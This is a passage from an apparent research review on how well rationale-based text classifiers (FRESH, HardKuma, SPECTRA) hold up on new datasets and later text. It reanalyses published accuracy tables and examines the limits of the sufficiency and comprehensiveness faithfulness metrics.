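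| Tested on | Training set with more overlap | Gap to full text | Training set with less overlap | Gap to full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB (42%) | 4.9 | Yelp (31%) | 27.5 |
| IMDB | SST (13%) | 2.5 | Yelp (8%) | 10.6 |
| Yelp | SST (18%) | −0.2 | IMDB (16%) | 3.2 |
| Music | Pantry (44%) | 1.8 | Instruments (37%) | 1.3 |
| Pantry | Instruments (54%) | 3.7 | Music (40%) | 5.5 |
| Instruments | Pantry (51%) | 0.7 | Music (33%) | 3.2 |

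In five of the six rows, the model whose choices are closer to the in-domain model's also loses less accuracy, as the researchers first expected. With DeepLift, this holds in four of the six. Six comparisons are too few to settle the matter, and the two most striking rows both come from Yelp-trained models. Still, this evidence weighs against the idea that disagreement with the in-domain model is a good sign.

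A model can do well on another dataset without picking many of the same words as a model trained on it. When the training data was music reviews and the test data was instrument reviews, the words DeepLift picked overlapped with the in-domain model's by only 16%, less than the 21% for random choices. FRESH still scored 57.4, less than four points below the model that used the full text. Reviews often express the same opinion several times, so two models can pick different words and both be right.

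None of these measurements identifies a spurious word. That would require data with known spurious words, for instance ones the researchers planted.

### Tests on newer models

The study's models were already modest in 2022, and no later study appears to have repeated its comparison with newer select-then-predict models, except in work on training methods meant to improve transfer. Recent papers on rationales mostly address other questions. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) evaluates rationales by their agreement with human markings and by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains a select-then-predict student model that learns from a teacher model's selections and predictions as well as its own attempts. It reports that the student predicts significantly better. This might also help on new datasets,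 but the DeepLift results show that better in-domain accuracy does not guarantee it.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) comes closer to a cross-dataset test. It uses AURC-8, a collection of texts that people labelled as argumentative or not with respect to a topic, and one version of the data has different topics in the training and test sets. Both sets still come from the same collection, though, and the study is about how the sufficiency of rationales relates to what models learn from them in training.

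The 2022 numbers may not carry over to much larger models, since replacing a bi-LSTM with BERT cut the drop for full-text models on new datasets from 15.0 to 6.4 points. But the loss from selecting words did not shrink with it. On new datasets, FRESH with BERT fell further below its full-text counterpart than HardKuma with a bi-LSTM did, and the gap was still 2.7 points without the Yelp-trained models. Better language models may therefore reduce the loss from a change of dataset without removing the extra loss from showing the classifier only a few words.

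## Accuracy on text written after the training data

Researchers split a dataset by date, train a model on the older texts and test it on the newer ones. This keeps the source and the labels the same, whereas moving from restaurant reviews to film reviews changes the topic, vocabulary and length of the texts all at once. It also matches how classifiers are used in practice, on texts newer than their training data.

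Random test splits tend to hide the effect of time. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found that these splits usually overestimate how well a model will do on new text from similar sources. In one test, they trained the same headline generator on news from 1994–1998 and on news from 1999–2003, then ran both versions on news from 2004. The version trained on older news scored 0.35 for word overlap with the real headlines, and the other scored 0.41. Part of the difference came from headline writers switching from "U.S." to "US".

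### Six datasets split by date

Zhao and colleagues ran the main test of select-then-predict models on text written after the training data in 2022. They trained each model on the earlier part of a dataset, then tested it on unseen texts from the same period and on two sets of later texts. The last column below shows the time between the median dates of the training texts and the latest test set.

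| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Training period | Latest test period | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | news topic, 4 labels | 9,358 | Aug 2004 – Dec 2006 | Jan – Feb 2008 | 3.0 |
| X-FACT | truth of short statements, 6 labels | 7,232 | Apr 1995 – Aug 2016 | Sep 2017 – Nov 2018 | 5.7 |
| FactCheck | true story or misinformation | 7,446 | Sep 1995 – May 2019 | May 2020 – Jul 2021 | 4.5 |
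| Music | Amazon reviews, 3 labels | 101,774 | Aug 1998 – May 2016 | Dec 2016 – Sep 2018 | 2.9 |
| Pantry | Amazon reviews, 3 labels | 82,566 | Apr 2006 – Jul 2017 | Jan – Oct 2018 | 1.8 |
| Yelp | restaurant reviews, 5 labels | 8,540 | Feb 2005 – Dec 2018 | Jan 2021 – Jan 2022 | 10.0 |

FRESH used BERT and kept 20% of the words. HardKuma and SPECTRA used bi-LSTMs. All scores are macro-F1 averaged over five random seeds. The Yelp scores are much lower than those in the cross-dataset study because the models had to choose between five labels instead of two.

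### FRESH mostly follows BERT

The table compares FRESH, using scaled attention, with full-text BERT. Each cell gives the score on the same-period test, then on the latest test, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | Full-text BERT | Change | FRESH | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 89.1 (0.5) → 85.5 (0.5) | −3.6 | 87.0 (0.6) → 83.3 (0.3) | −3.7 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 (2.4) → 38.2 (1.7) | 0.0 | 32.5 (1.7) → 30.0 (2.6) | −2.5 |
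| FactCheck | 71.1 (1.9) → 73.5 (1.7) | +2.4 | 71.8 (0.2) → 74.2 (0.1) | +2.4 |
| Music | 69.3 (2.5) → 58.2 (1.1) | −11.1 | 63.6 (0.9) → 50.2 (0.9) | −13.4 |
| Pantry | 69.6 (1.5) → 68.1 (2.5) | −1.5 | 62.2 (1.0) → 57.8 (0.9) | −4.4 |
| Yelp | 60.3 (0.6) → 61.0 (0.7) | +0.7 | 56.5 (0.4) → 58.5 (0.7) | +2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that FRESH generally mirrors BERT over time, with X-FACT as the only exception. This describes AGNews, FactCheck and Yelp well. Averaged over the six datasets, FRESH's gap to BERT grows from 4.0 to 5.1 points, while in the cross-dataset study it nearly doubled.

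The Amazon reviews also look like exceptions. On pantry reviews, the gap grows from 7.4 points to 9.3 in the first later period and 10.3 in the latest. On music reviews, it rises from 5.7 to 11.2, then falls to 8.0. A rough calculation from the published deviations, treating all runs as independent, puts the initial rise on music reviews at about four standard errors and the growth on pantry reviews at about two. The gap on X-FACT widens by only 1.3 standard errors, so the evidence is weakest for the exception that the researchers name. They suggest that X-FACT is hard for FRESH because it has many labels and few training texts. But the gap shrank on Yelp, which has nearly as many labels and a similar amount of training data.

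Zhao and colleagues also ran FRESH with DeepLift and input times gradient, which had scored lower on faithfulness. Between text from the training period and the latest text, BERT loses 2.2 points on average, FRESH with scaled attention loses 3.3, and FRESH with either of the other two methods loses about 4.5. The worst case is input times gradient on FactCheck, where FRESH falls from 53.2 to 42.8 although BERT improves. On music reviews, though, DeepLift beats scaled attention in all three periods, with 56.3 against 50.2 in the latest.

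### HardKuma and SPECTRA keep up where they started level

| Dataset | Full-text bi-LSTM | Change | HardKuma | Change | SPECTRA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 84.4 (0.1) → 79.4 (0.6) | −5.0 | 81.9 (1.1) → 77.4 (1.5) | −4.5 | 80.4 (0.8) → 77.7 (1.9) | −2.7 |
| X-FACT | 34.3 (0.5) → 30.0 (1.9) | −4.3 | 9.9 (0.0) → 12.5 (0.0) | +2.6 | 22.0 (5.7) → 20.6 (7.3) | −1.4 |
| FactCheck | 55.6 (3.2) → 49.8 (3.6) | −5.8 | 47.3 (2.7) → 41.9 (2.3) | −5.4 | 50.5 (6.5) → 43.2 (6.4) | −7.3 |
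| Music | 66.4 (1.0) → 54.4 (1.2) | −12.0 | 65.8 (1.7) → 52.1 (1.2) | −13.7 | 43.0 (2.9) → 39.0 (3.6) | −4.0 |
| Pantry | 67.4 (0.6) → 67.0 (0.9) | −0.4 | 63.5 (1.0) → 62.7 (1.1) | −0.8 | 48.9 (1.4) → 51.5 (1.0) | +2.6 |
| Yelp | 39.1 (1.3) → 43.2 (1.8) | +4.1 | 19.4 (0.5) → 20.0 (0.8) | +0.6 | 32.8 (6.5) → 34.7 (5.8) | +1.9 |

Zhao and colleagues advise using HardKuma and SPECTRA on later text only where they already match the full-text model on text from the training period. Their example is HardKuma on music reviews, which starts 0.6 points behind the bi-LSTM and ends 2.3 behind. Both models lose at least 12 points over that time, so a rationale model can stay close to its full-text counterpart in accuracy while becoming much less accurate itself.

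They also give two examples of decline. The first is HardKuma on AGNews, which they say falls from 85% to 77%, but the 85% comes from a separate experiment with a random split of all the years and three times as much training data. Measured from the same-period test, HardKuma loses 4.5 points and the bi-LSTM loses 5.0, so selecting words did not make the decline worse. The second is SPECTRA on FactCheck, which falls by 7.3 points while the bi-LSTM falls by 5.8. SPECTRA's scores there vary by more than six points between runs, so a difference of 1.5 means little. The bi-LSTM falls to 49.8, about what random guessing would get on two equally common labels.

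Some of these models seem stable only because their accuracy was already low. On X-FACT, HardKuma's deviation across five runs is zero in every period, so all five runs almost certainly gave every statement the same label. Such a model gets a macro-F1 of 9.9 if 42% of the statements have that label and 12.5 if 60% do. Its apparent improvement would come entirely from that label becoming more common.

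SPECTRA starts 23 points behind the bi-LSTM on music reviews and 18 behind on pantry reviews, although it matched a full-text model on IMDB in Guerreiro and Martins's experiments. This may be because Zhao and colleagues replaced its word budget with a different constraint on the selection.

### Which words did the selector pick?

To find out why FRESH held up, Zhao and colleagues drew word clouds of the words that scaled attention selected most often in the same-period and latest test sets. On FactCheck, words such as "web", "site" and "published" gave way to "video", "social" and "post". On Yelp, most of the common words, including "delicious", "nice" and "amazing", stayed the same, but "experience" and "pretty" became prominent in the latest reviews. The researchers take this as a sign that the rationales reflect the drift, as misinformation moves to other media and reviewers write more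 about the look and feel of a restaurant.

The clouds show that the selector isn't tied to the most common words of the training period, but not that it adapted, because the texts themselves changed. Suppose "video" makes up one word in 1,000 in the older stories and three in 1,000 in the newer ones. A selector that keeps a random fifth of all words would pick "video" three times as often in the newer stories, so the word would still grow in the cloud. A better measure would be the share of all occurrences of "video" that the selector kept in each period.

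It's also unclear whether these are good words to select, because "site" and "post" describe where a story appeared, which is at best indirect evidence that it is false. FRESH's accuracy on FactCheck did not fall, so if the classifier relied on such words, they were still useful in 2021, though they may not remain so.

### How much did the text drift?

A model's score may stay stable because the model is robust to drift or because there was little drift. For Yelp, the second explanation is plausible. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks and measured how much performance fell when the training and test data came from different years. Over five years, F1 fell by as much as 40 points for predicting a politician's party from a tweet, but by only about one point for predicting Yelp ratings.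 Yelp's vocabulary also changed far less than that of most other sources. The ten-year gap in the Yelp data is therefore probably not a severe test of robustness to drift.

Another weakness is how little time the later periods cover. The latest AGNews set covers 50 days. The latest Yelp set nominally covers more than a year, but Zhao and colleagues took the same number of reviews from each calendar year and their data ends on 19 January 2022, so half of the set comes from less than three weeks. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports seasonal patterns in how well models trained on one month of news do on other months. Results on a test set from January may therefore reflect the season, or a few big news stories, as much as the passing of years.

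The later test sets may also be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to drift. The bi-LSTM's score on Yelp rises by 4.1 points in 2021, although its training reviews end in 2018. Luu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the test set and changing the years of the training data. But according to Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, that design measures how much retraining on newer data would help, and can't show whether a model already in use is getting worse. Zhao and colleagues fixed the model and changed the test set, which is a suitable design for detecting that decline. The gap between the rationale model and the full-text model is still the safer measure, since both are tested on the same texts.

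A change in the mix of labels can make a test set harder. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found evidence of this in hate-speech detection, using training sets with matched label proportions. It could matter a lot for the music reviews, where negative labels are rare. Suppose a model catches 70% of negative reviews and wrongly labels 1% of the others as negative. If 4% of the reviews are negative, its F1 on that class is 0.72. If only 2% are, its F1 drops to 0.64, although its error rates on each class haven't changed. Zhao and colleagues list dates and sizes for each test set but not the label shares, so we can't tell how much of the large drop on music reviews comes from a change in the label mix.

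That drop isn't typical of Amazon reviews. Agarwal and Nenkova trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Amazon reviews from 2001–2003. Its F1 on negative reviews rose from 69.9 for 2004–2006 to 73.9 for 2016–2018. When they trained it to sort New York Times articles by subject, its macro-F1 fell from 84.2 to 78.2 over a similar span.

Overlap between BERT's pre-training text and the test periods doesn't explain which of its scores held up in the study by Zhao and colleagues, although a model that has already read text from the test period may be less affected by new words. Agarwal and Nenkova date BERT's pre-training text to 2018 at the latest. FactCheck and Yelp are the two datasets whose latest texts were all written after that, and BERT did slightly better on both. Its biggest losses were on music reviews and AGNews, whose test periods fall almost entirely within the years that the pre-training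 text covers.

Researchers could check for drift before interpreting the scores. Ozechi (2026) does this for payment fraud in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* He trains a classifier to tell whether a transaction comes from the training period or a later one, first from the transaction's features alone and then with the fraud label added. If adding the label improves the classifier, the link between features and label has probably changed, which is concept drift in the strict sense. More than half of the features in his data had shifted, but adding the label did not help, so he found no sign of concept drift. Zhao and colleagues use "temporal concept drift" in their title but report no such test. Their later texts have different dates, and some have different words, but we don't know whether the same words came to imply different labels.

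### What a split by date can separate

Time and topic are still confounded. The latest FactCheck stories, for instance, date from the pandemic, so they differ from the older ones in subject as well as age. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that anyone can fully separate the two, because even a single source covers different topics in different years.

Splitting the data by date largely removes the problem of unfamiliar rationale lengths. FRESH kept 20% of the words in training and in every test, so its rationale lengths changed only as much as the text lengths did. HardKuma's rationale lengths, which the appendix appears to give as percentages of the text, differed by less than four points between the same-period and latest tests. The difference was far larger when HardKuma was trained on film-review sentences and tested on Yelp.

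With rationale lengths this steady, selecting words reduced accuracy only slightly more on later text than on text from the training period, and far less than it did for FRESH between Yelp and SST. This is consistent with very short rationales having caused part of that failure, but it is only weak evidence because the vocabulary also changes much less between two years of Yelp reviews than between restaurant and film reviews.

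## Whether rationales stay sufficient under a shift, and how that is measured

Accuracy on out-of-domain text measures whether a classifier can still recover the label from a rationale. "Sufficient" can also mean that the rationale alone leads to the same prediction a full-text model would make from the whole text, which accuracy doesn't measure. Chrysostomou and Aletras also measured sufficiency in this second sense, as did Zhao and colleagues, but both groups did so only for post-hoc rationales. They fine-tuned BERT on full texts, ranked the words with attribution methods, and checked how BERT's prediction changed when it received only the top-ranked words.

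Neither group calculated these scores for HardKuma or for FRESH's final classifier, because those classifiers never read the full text and so have no full-text prediction to compare with. Both groups instead used accuracy as a proxy, and counted the rationales as good if the classifier did nearly as well as a full-text model. Any finding that rationales became more sufficient on new text is therefore about BERT and an attribution method. It applies to FRESH only indirectly, because FRESH uses the same methods to pick its words.

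### The formulas

Let p be the probability that BERT gives to the label it predicted from the full text. The scores compare p for four inputs: the full text, the rationale alone, the text without the rationale, and an empty input in which every word vector is zero.

Sufficiency: S = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale))

Normalised sufficiency: (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Comprehensiveness: C = max(0, p(full) − p(rest))

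Normalised comprehensiveness: C / (1 − S₀)

S₀ is the sufficiency of the empty input, 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(empty)). Higher is better for both normalised scores, and the true label plays no part in either. If BERT is most confident on the full text, the formulas simplify:

Normalised sufficiency = (p(rationale) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

Normalised comprehensiveness = (p(full) − p(rest)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

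Both measures are divided by how much the full text raises the model's confidence compared with no text. Normalised sufficiency is the share of that increase that remains when the model sees only the rationale, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share lost when the rationale is removed.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) introduced the normalisation in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. Without it, almost any rationale for a positive review would look sufficient if the model answers "positive" with 90% confidence on an empty input. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same normalisation to make comparisons across models and tasks fairer.

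Both groups calculated the scores for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. The averages in the cross-dataset study are probably a fifth too low. Its appendix gives separate scores for the three shorter lengths, so the score for 50% can be calculated from the average. If the published figures are averages of four scores, the top 50% of words ranked by scaled attention were less sufficient than the top 20% in 17 of the 18 combinations of training and test data, which is hard to believe. If Chrysostomou and Aletras instead divided the total by five, perhaps because they also counted a rationale of zero words, the scores for 50% are a plausible 0.73 to 0.94. This error wouldn't change the order of the methods, but it would make every gap between them look a fifth smaller.

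### How lower confidence can raise the score

Suppose BERT has learned from restaurant reviews and then receives a film review. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text | Full text | Rationale | Empty input | Confidence lost | Normalised sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67 |
| Film review | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 |

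The film rationale gets the higher score, although BERT is less confident in its prediction from that rationale (0.65) than from the restaurant one (0.80). This is because BERT was also less confident when it read the full film review.

Normalisation corrects for this only if the full text's and the rationale's leads over the empty input shrink in proportion. In the example, the full text's lead shrinks by more than half, from 0.45 to 0.20, while the rationale's shrinks by exactly half. If the film rationale's probability had been 0.63, the score would have stayed at about 0.67. Such uneven shrinkage could easily happen on real text if unfamiliar words make BERT unsure about the whole review but the rationale still contains "superb". A small denominator also makes the score more erratic. A change of 0.05 in the rationale's probability moves the restaurant score by 0.11 and the film score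 by 0.25.

The example shows that scores calculated from a model's confidence need not fall when its confidence does. Chrysostomou and Aletras expected the scores to fall on new datasets, as accuracy does. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that they should, because a well-calibrated model that is less accurate is also less confident.

### Random words also score higher on some new datasets

With scaled attention, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were each higher on the new dataset than on the model's own test set in seven of the twelve transfers. Chrysostomou and Aletras call these increases misleading because randomly chosen words often scored higher too. Comprehensiveness for random words rose in ten of the twelve transfers.

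Their clearest case is the BERT model trained on Yelp. Its sufficiency with scaled attention rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but the score for random words rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the margin over chance shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. Input times gradient and integrated gradients scored 0.41 on SST, no better than random. This is also the transfer on which FRESH with scaled attention did worst. The researchers therefore recommend using an attribution method on new text only if it beats the random baseline, and they treat a bigger margin as a sign of a more faithful explanation.

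| Trained on → tested on | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Random | Margin | Comprehensiveness: scaled attention | Random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → SST | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| SST → IMDB | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| SST → Yelp | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| IMDB → IMDB | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| IMDB → SST | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
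| IMDB → Yelp | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Yelp → Yelp | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Yelp → SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Sufficiency sometimes still rises on new datasets after subtracting the random baseline. For the model trained on SST, scaled attention's margin over random words grows on both new datasets. From Yelp to IMDB, scaled attention gains only 0.02, but random words lose 0.05, so the margin nearly doubles. Over all twelve transfers, including the Amazon ones, the margin rises in six, falls in five and stays the same in one. It averages 0.18 both in-domain and out-of-domain. These scores therefore give no sign that scaled attention generally becomes more or less faithful on new datasets.

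The margins follow text length. For all six training sets, the test set with the shortest texts has the smallest margin or ties for it. That test set is SST for the film and Yelp models, and pantry reviews for the Amazon models. So part of the apparent effect of the new domain may come from text length.

The shortest rationales show how little the score can distinguish between attribution methods on such texts. Keeping 2% of an average SST sentence means keeping one word at most. At that length, all five attribution methods and the random baseline scored between 0.46 and 0.48 for the model trained on Yelp, although an empty input, represented as a row of zeros, scores 0 by definition. This is probably because a nearly empty sentence differs from a row of zeros in ways unrelated to its words, such as the special markers that BERT adds to its input. A less likely explanation is that any single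 word restores nearly half of BERT's confidence.

### The same scores on later text

Zhao and colleagues divided each method's score by the random score, so a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. The table gives these ratios for scaled attention on text from the training period, the first later period and the latest period.

| Dataset | Sufficiency ratio | Comprehensiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 1.51 → 1.48 → 1.49 | 2.95 → 2.96 → 3.08 |
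| X-FACT | 1.16 → 1.15 → 1.14 | 1.64 → 1.74 → 1.58 |
| FactCheck | 2.80 → 1.15 → 1.26 | 2.85 → 0.99 → 1.06 |
| Music | 1.31 → 1.19 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 2.63 → 2.52 |
| Pantry | 2.18 → 2.14 → 2.06 | 2.14 → 2.13 → 2.12 |
| Yelp | 2.16 → 2.39 → 2.39 | 2.52 → 2.30 → 2.27 |

They tested eight attribution methods and found no common pattern over time. Some scores rose and others fell, often regardless of what happened to accuracy. They single out scaled attention as the most robust method and write that it beats the random baseline by a large margin in all settings. This fits five of the datasets reasonably well, but on FactCheck the comprehensiveness of scaled attention drops from nearly three times the random score to about equal to it. The accuracy of BERT and FRESH on FactCheck didn't fall over the same period, so monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the change. Someone looking only at comprehensiveness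 would have concluded that the explanations had stopped working.

A ratio is harder to interpret than a margin, because its maximum depends on the baseline. A perfect method gets a ratio of 10 if random words score 0.10, but only 2.4 if they score 0.41, as they did when a model trained on Yelp was tested on SST. A ratio can therefore fall because random words became more sufficient, even if the method's score stayed the same. Reporting both raw scores, as the cross-dataset study does, avoids this problem.

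### Do the scores predict FRESH's accuracy?

If sufficiency measures how much of the evidence a rationale contains, then the attribution methods whose rationales score highest on sufficiency should give FRESH the best accuracy. A developer could then use the scores to choose a method without training a new classifier for each one. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this prediction by computing Spearman's rank correlation between the sufficiency scores and FRESH's macro-F1 for each of the 18 combinations of training and test data.

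The correlations with sufficiency ranged from −0.67 to 0.97. Of the 36 correlations (18 for each score), only four were significant, three of them out-of-domain. The researchers conclude that the scores can't be used as early indicators of FRESH's accuracy.

Each correlation is calculated from only five attribution methods, so a single one means very little. If there are no ties, a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, comes up by chance about 8% of the time. Five of the nine Amazon rows also include the suspect integrated-gradients results for FRESH, which repeat other methods' scores.

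Across the 18 rows, nearly all the correlations are positive, averaging 0.41 for sufficiency and 0.36 for comprehensiveness. Scaled attention has the highest sufficiency in all 18 rows and the highest or joint-highest FRESH accuracy in 17. Both averages are below 0.5, the correlation expected when two rankings of five methods agree on the top one and order the other four at random. So the scores identified the best method but did not help rank the other four.

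The advice to discard any method that scores below random on sufficiency would have ruled out DeepLift, one of the two best methods for FRESH. On pantry reviews, with BERT trained and tested on the same kind of text, the words DeepLift selected had a sufficiency of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for random words and 0.28 for input times gradient. Yet FRESH reached a macro-F1 of 67.2 with DeepLift and 48.6 with input times gradient.

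Yelp to SST is the only row where scaled attention did not have the highest accuracy. It had the highest sufficiency of the five methods there but the lowest FRESH score. The sufficiency score was therefore most misleading on this transfer, where a warning would have been most useful.

### A reader that learns from the rationales

Zhao and colleagues found the same conflict on text split by date. On AGNews, DeepLift's words were less sufficient than random ones in every period, but FRESH was more accurate with DeepLift than with input times gradient. To investigate, they trained FRESH's classifier to reproduce the full-text BERT's predictions from the rationales, whether or not those predictions were correct. They call this classifier a layperson, because it stands in for a reader who sees only the explanation and has to guess what the model decided. (*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization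 of NLP Models* (2021) also uses the full-text model's predictions in place of the true labels, but to measure how far the F1 score drops.)

The stand-in reader's results cast doubt on sufficiency as a measure, because they did not fully match its ranking of scaled attention first, input times gradient second and DeepLift third. Scaled attention came first on most datasets, but DeepLift consistently beat input times gradient and sometimes beat scaled attention too. On both later sets of Yelp reviews, the reader matched BERT's prediction about 80% of the time with DeepLift's words and about 55% of the time with those from input times gradient. On FactCheck, the reader with scaled attention agreed with BERT close to 100% of the time in all three periods, although the sufficiency ratio for the same method had fallen by more than half.

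The researchers conclude that sufficiency isn't trustworthy on later text, and they also doubt it on text from the training period. Their result shows that sufficiency and the reader test measure different things, but not that the reader test is the better measure of faithfulness.

The reader learns from rationales, so, like FRESH's final classifier, it may benefit from a decision hidden in the choice of words. DeepLift scores words by their effect on the prediction, so its selection can reveal BERT's prediction even if BERT relied heavily on words outside the rationale. This can't fully explain DeepLift's lead, because input times gradient also scores words for the predicted class and did much worse. Still, good agreement shows only that the rationale conveys BERT's prediction, while faithfulness also requires that BERT used those words to make it.

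### What happens when most of the words are missing

One clear advantage of the stand-in reader is that it was trained on fragments, whereas the sufficiency score is computed by giving fragments to a BERT model trained on complete texts. Critics have long objected that such a model may lose confidence because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because the evidence is gone.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for a particular trained model, there is no doubt that removing the words changed the prediction. They argue instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data about which words count as evidence. But on inputs unlike anything in the training data, the model's output depends heavily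 on other factors, such as the random seed and the training settings.

One example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test how important a word is, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token and measures the change in the model's confidence. The model's input is then the mask token alone, which never occurred in training. Two training runs could therefore produce models that agree on every real word but give different outputs for the mask, and so different importance scores.

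This problem is especially severe for the normalised scores, because they divide by a quantity that depends on the model's output for an input of zeros. In the restaurant example, the full text got 0.95, the rationale 0.80 and the empty input 0.50, which gave a score of 0.67. If another training run changed only the empty input's value, to 0.70, the score would fall to 0.40. At 0.20, it would rise to 0.80.

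The empty input can also make the average score depend on the mix of labels. Suppose the model gives an empty input a 0.70 probability of being positive and 0.30 of being negative. With the same 0.95 and 0.80 as before, a review the model classifies as positive scores 0.40, and one it classifies as negative scores 0.77. The average is 0.58 if half the predictions are positive and 0.44 if 90% are. A new dataset with more positive reviews would appear to have less sufficient rationales, even though the explanations had not changed. Carton and colleagues found such a difference between classes in WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. Normalised sufficiency was much lower for comments without an attack, whose rationales were barely more informative than an empty input. They also found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can keep changing considerably during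 training after accuracy has levelled off.

The random baseline partly addresses this, since random fragments are equally unusual inputs for the model and the comparison uses the same empty input. But the remaining difference still may not reflect what the model learned from data.

Hase and colleagues propose training models on fragments as well as full texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Models trained this way were much more robust to missing words and lost an average of only 0.7 points of accuracy over six datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg included similar training in their predict-select-verify proposal. Under a domain shift, though, it would probably help only partly, because a model trained on fragments of Yelp reviews has still not been trained on fragments of film reviews.

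The same paper also compares methods with random search, which tries many random rationales for a text and keeps the one with the best score. This is a tougher baseline than a single random selection. Given the same amount of computation, only the paper's own search method consistently beat random search, while established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not. A method can therefore comfortably beat a single random selection and still miss better rationales that random search would find.

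### A decline over time in payment-fraud data

Ozechi found that explanations become less faithful as data drifts, which seems to conflict with the higher scores on new datasets. However, his evidence comes from payment transactions with 376 features and no text. He used an Isolation Forest, which flags a transaction as anomalous if few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. The explanations came from ExIFFI, a method designed for such models, which ranks features by their role in those splits.

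His measure of fidelity is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency. He replaced a transaction's five top-ranked features with their median values from the training period and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score, then did the same with random features as a control. Replacing a single feature selected by ExIFFI changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, so the ranking contains information about the model.

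He trained one model on the earliest 60% of the transactions and tested it on four later periods. Replacing its top five features changed the score by 3.49% in the first period and 3.17% in the last, so the effect shrank by 9.1% in relative terms. For four models trained on the later periods, the effect shrank by 3.5% to 10.7%.

These declines are small and could have causes other than less accurate explanations. Over the same four periods, the share of total importance that ExIFFI assigned to the top five features fell from about 18% to 17%, and the effective number of features in an explanation rose from 206 to 222. If the model does rely on more features, replacing five of them should matter less, even if the explanation is perfectly accurate. Ozechi doesn't report a random control for each period of this comparison, so we can't tell whether the model became less sensitive to any replacement.

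Ozechi's other, stronger result comes from using the original model's explanations to choose which features to replace in models retrained on more recent data. The effect was only 72% to 77% as large as with each new model's own explanations, but still about 14 to 16 times as large as with features chosen at random. The gap did not widen over time. He advises regenerating explanations whenever the model changes, which seems sensible for text models too, although his experiment doesn't test them. He limits his findings to this combination of dataset, model type and explanation method.

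### Can attributions predict accuracy on new text?

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't take into account which words a rationale contains. A person who knows how a model is likely to fail could look at which words it relies on. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) automated this idea in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. They tried to rank several full-text models with similar in-domain accuracy by their accuracy on a new dataset, using only ten examples from it.

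One of their tests uses HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" does not imply "The manager knew the athlete", but a model may say it does because the second sentence appears word for word in the first. The researchers added up the attribution scores to show how much each model relied on the shared words, and predicted that models that relied on them more would do worse. They call such a calculation a factor. The obvious alternative is to label the ten examples and compare the models' accuracy on them.

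The table shows the percentage of model pairs that each approach ranked correctly. The models in each pair had the same architecture but different training. PAWS is a set of paraphrase questions in which swapped words change the meaning. Random guessing gets about 50%.

| Test data | Accuracy on ten examples | Factor for the known shortcut | Other general factors | Model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
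| HANS, shared word sequence | 90.6 | 91.3 | 50.4–69.2 | 40.4 |
| HANS, shared clause | 81.6 | 87.1 | 50.6–75.2 | 52.8 |
| PAWS | 88.7 | 91.4 | 56.6–74.3 | 9.2 |

A factor designed for the known shortcut beats accuracy on ten examples, but by no more than a few points in two of the three tests. Factors that don't target the shortcut do much worse. A developer with an unfamiliar dataset usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, and Singhal and colleagues recommend accuracy on a few labelled examples as more reliable in that case.

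For models with different architectures, accuracy on ten examples ranked only 61% of pairs correctly, while two of the general factors reached 83%. But each dataset had just three pairs of models. For individual pairs on PAWS, some factors were right nearly 100% of the time and others nearly 0%. The attributions clearly distinguished the models but did not reliably show which one would be more accurate.

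The confidence column also matters for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because both scores are calculated entirely from confidence values. PAWS is another case in which higher confidence on new text went with lower accuracy. Ranking the models by confidence was right only 9.2% of the time, so the more confident model was nearly always the less accurate one.

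## Controlled tests with planted correlations and added sentences

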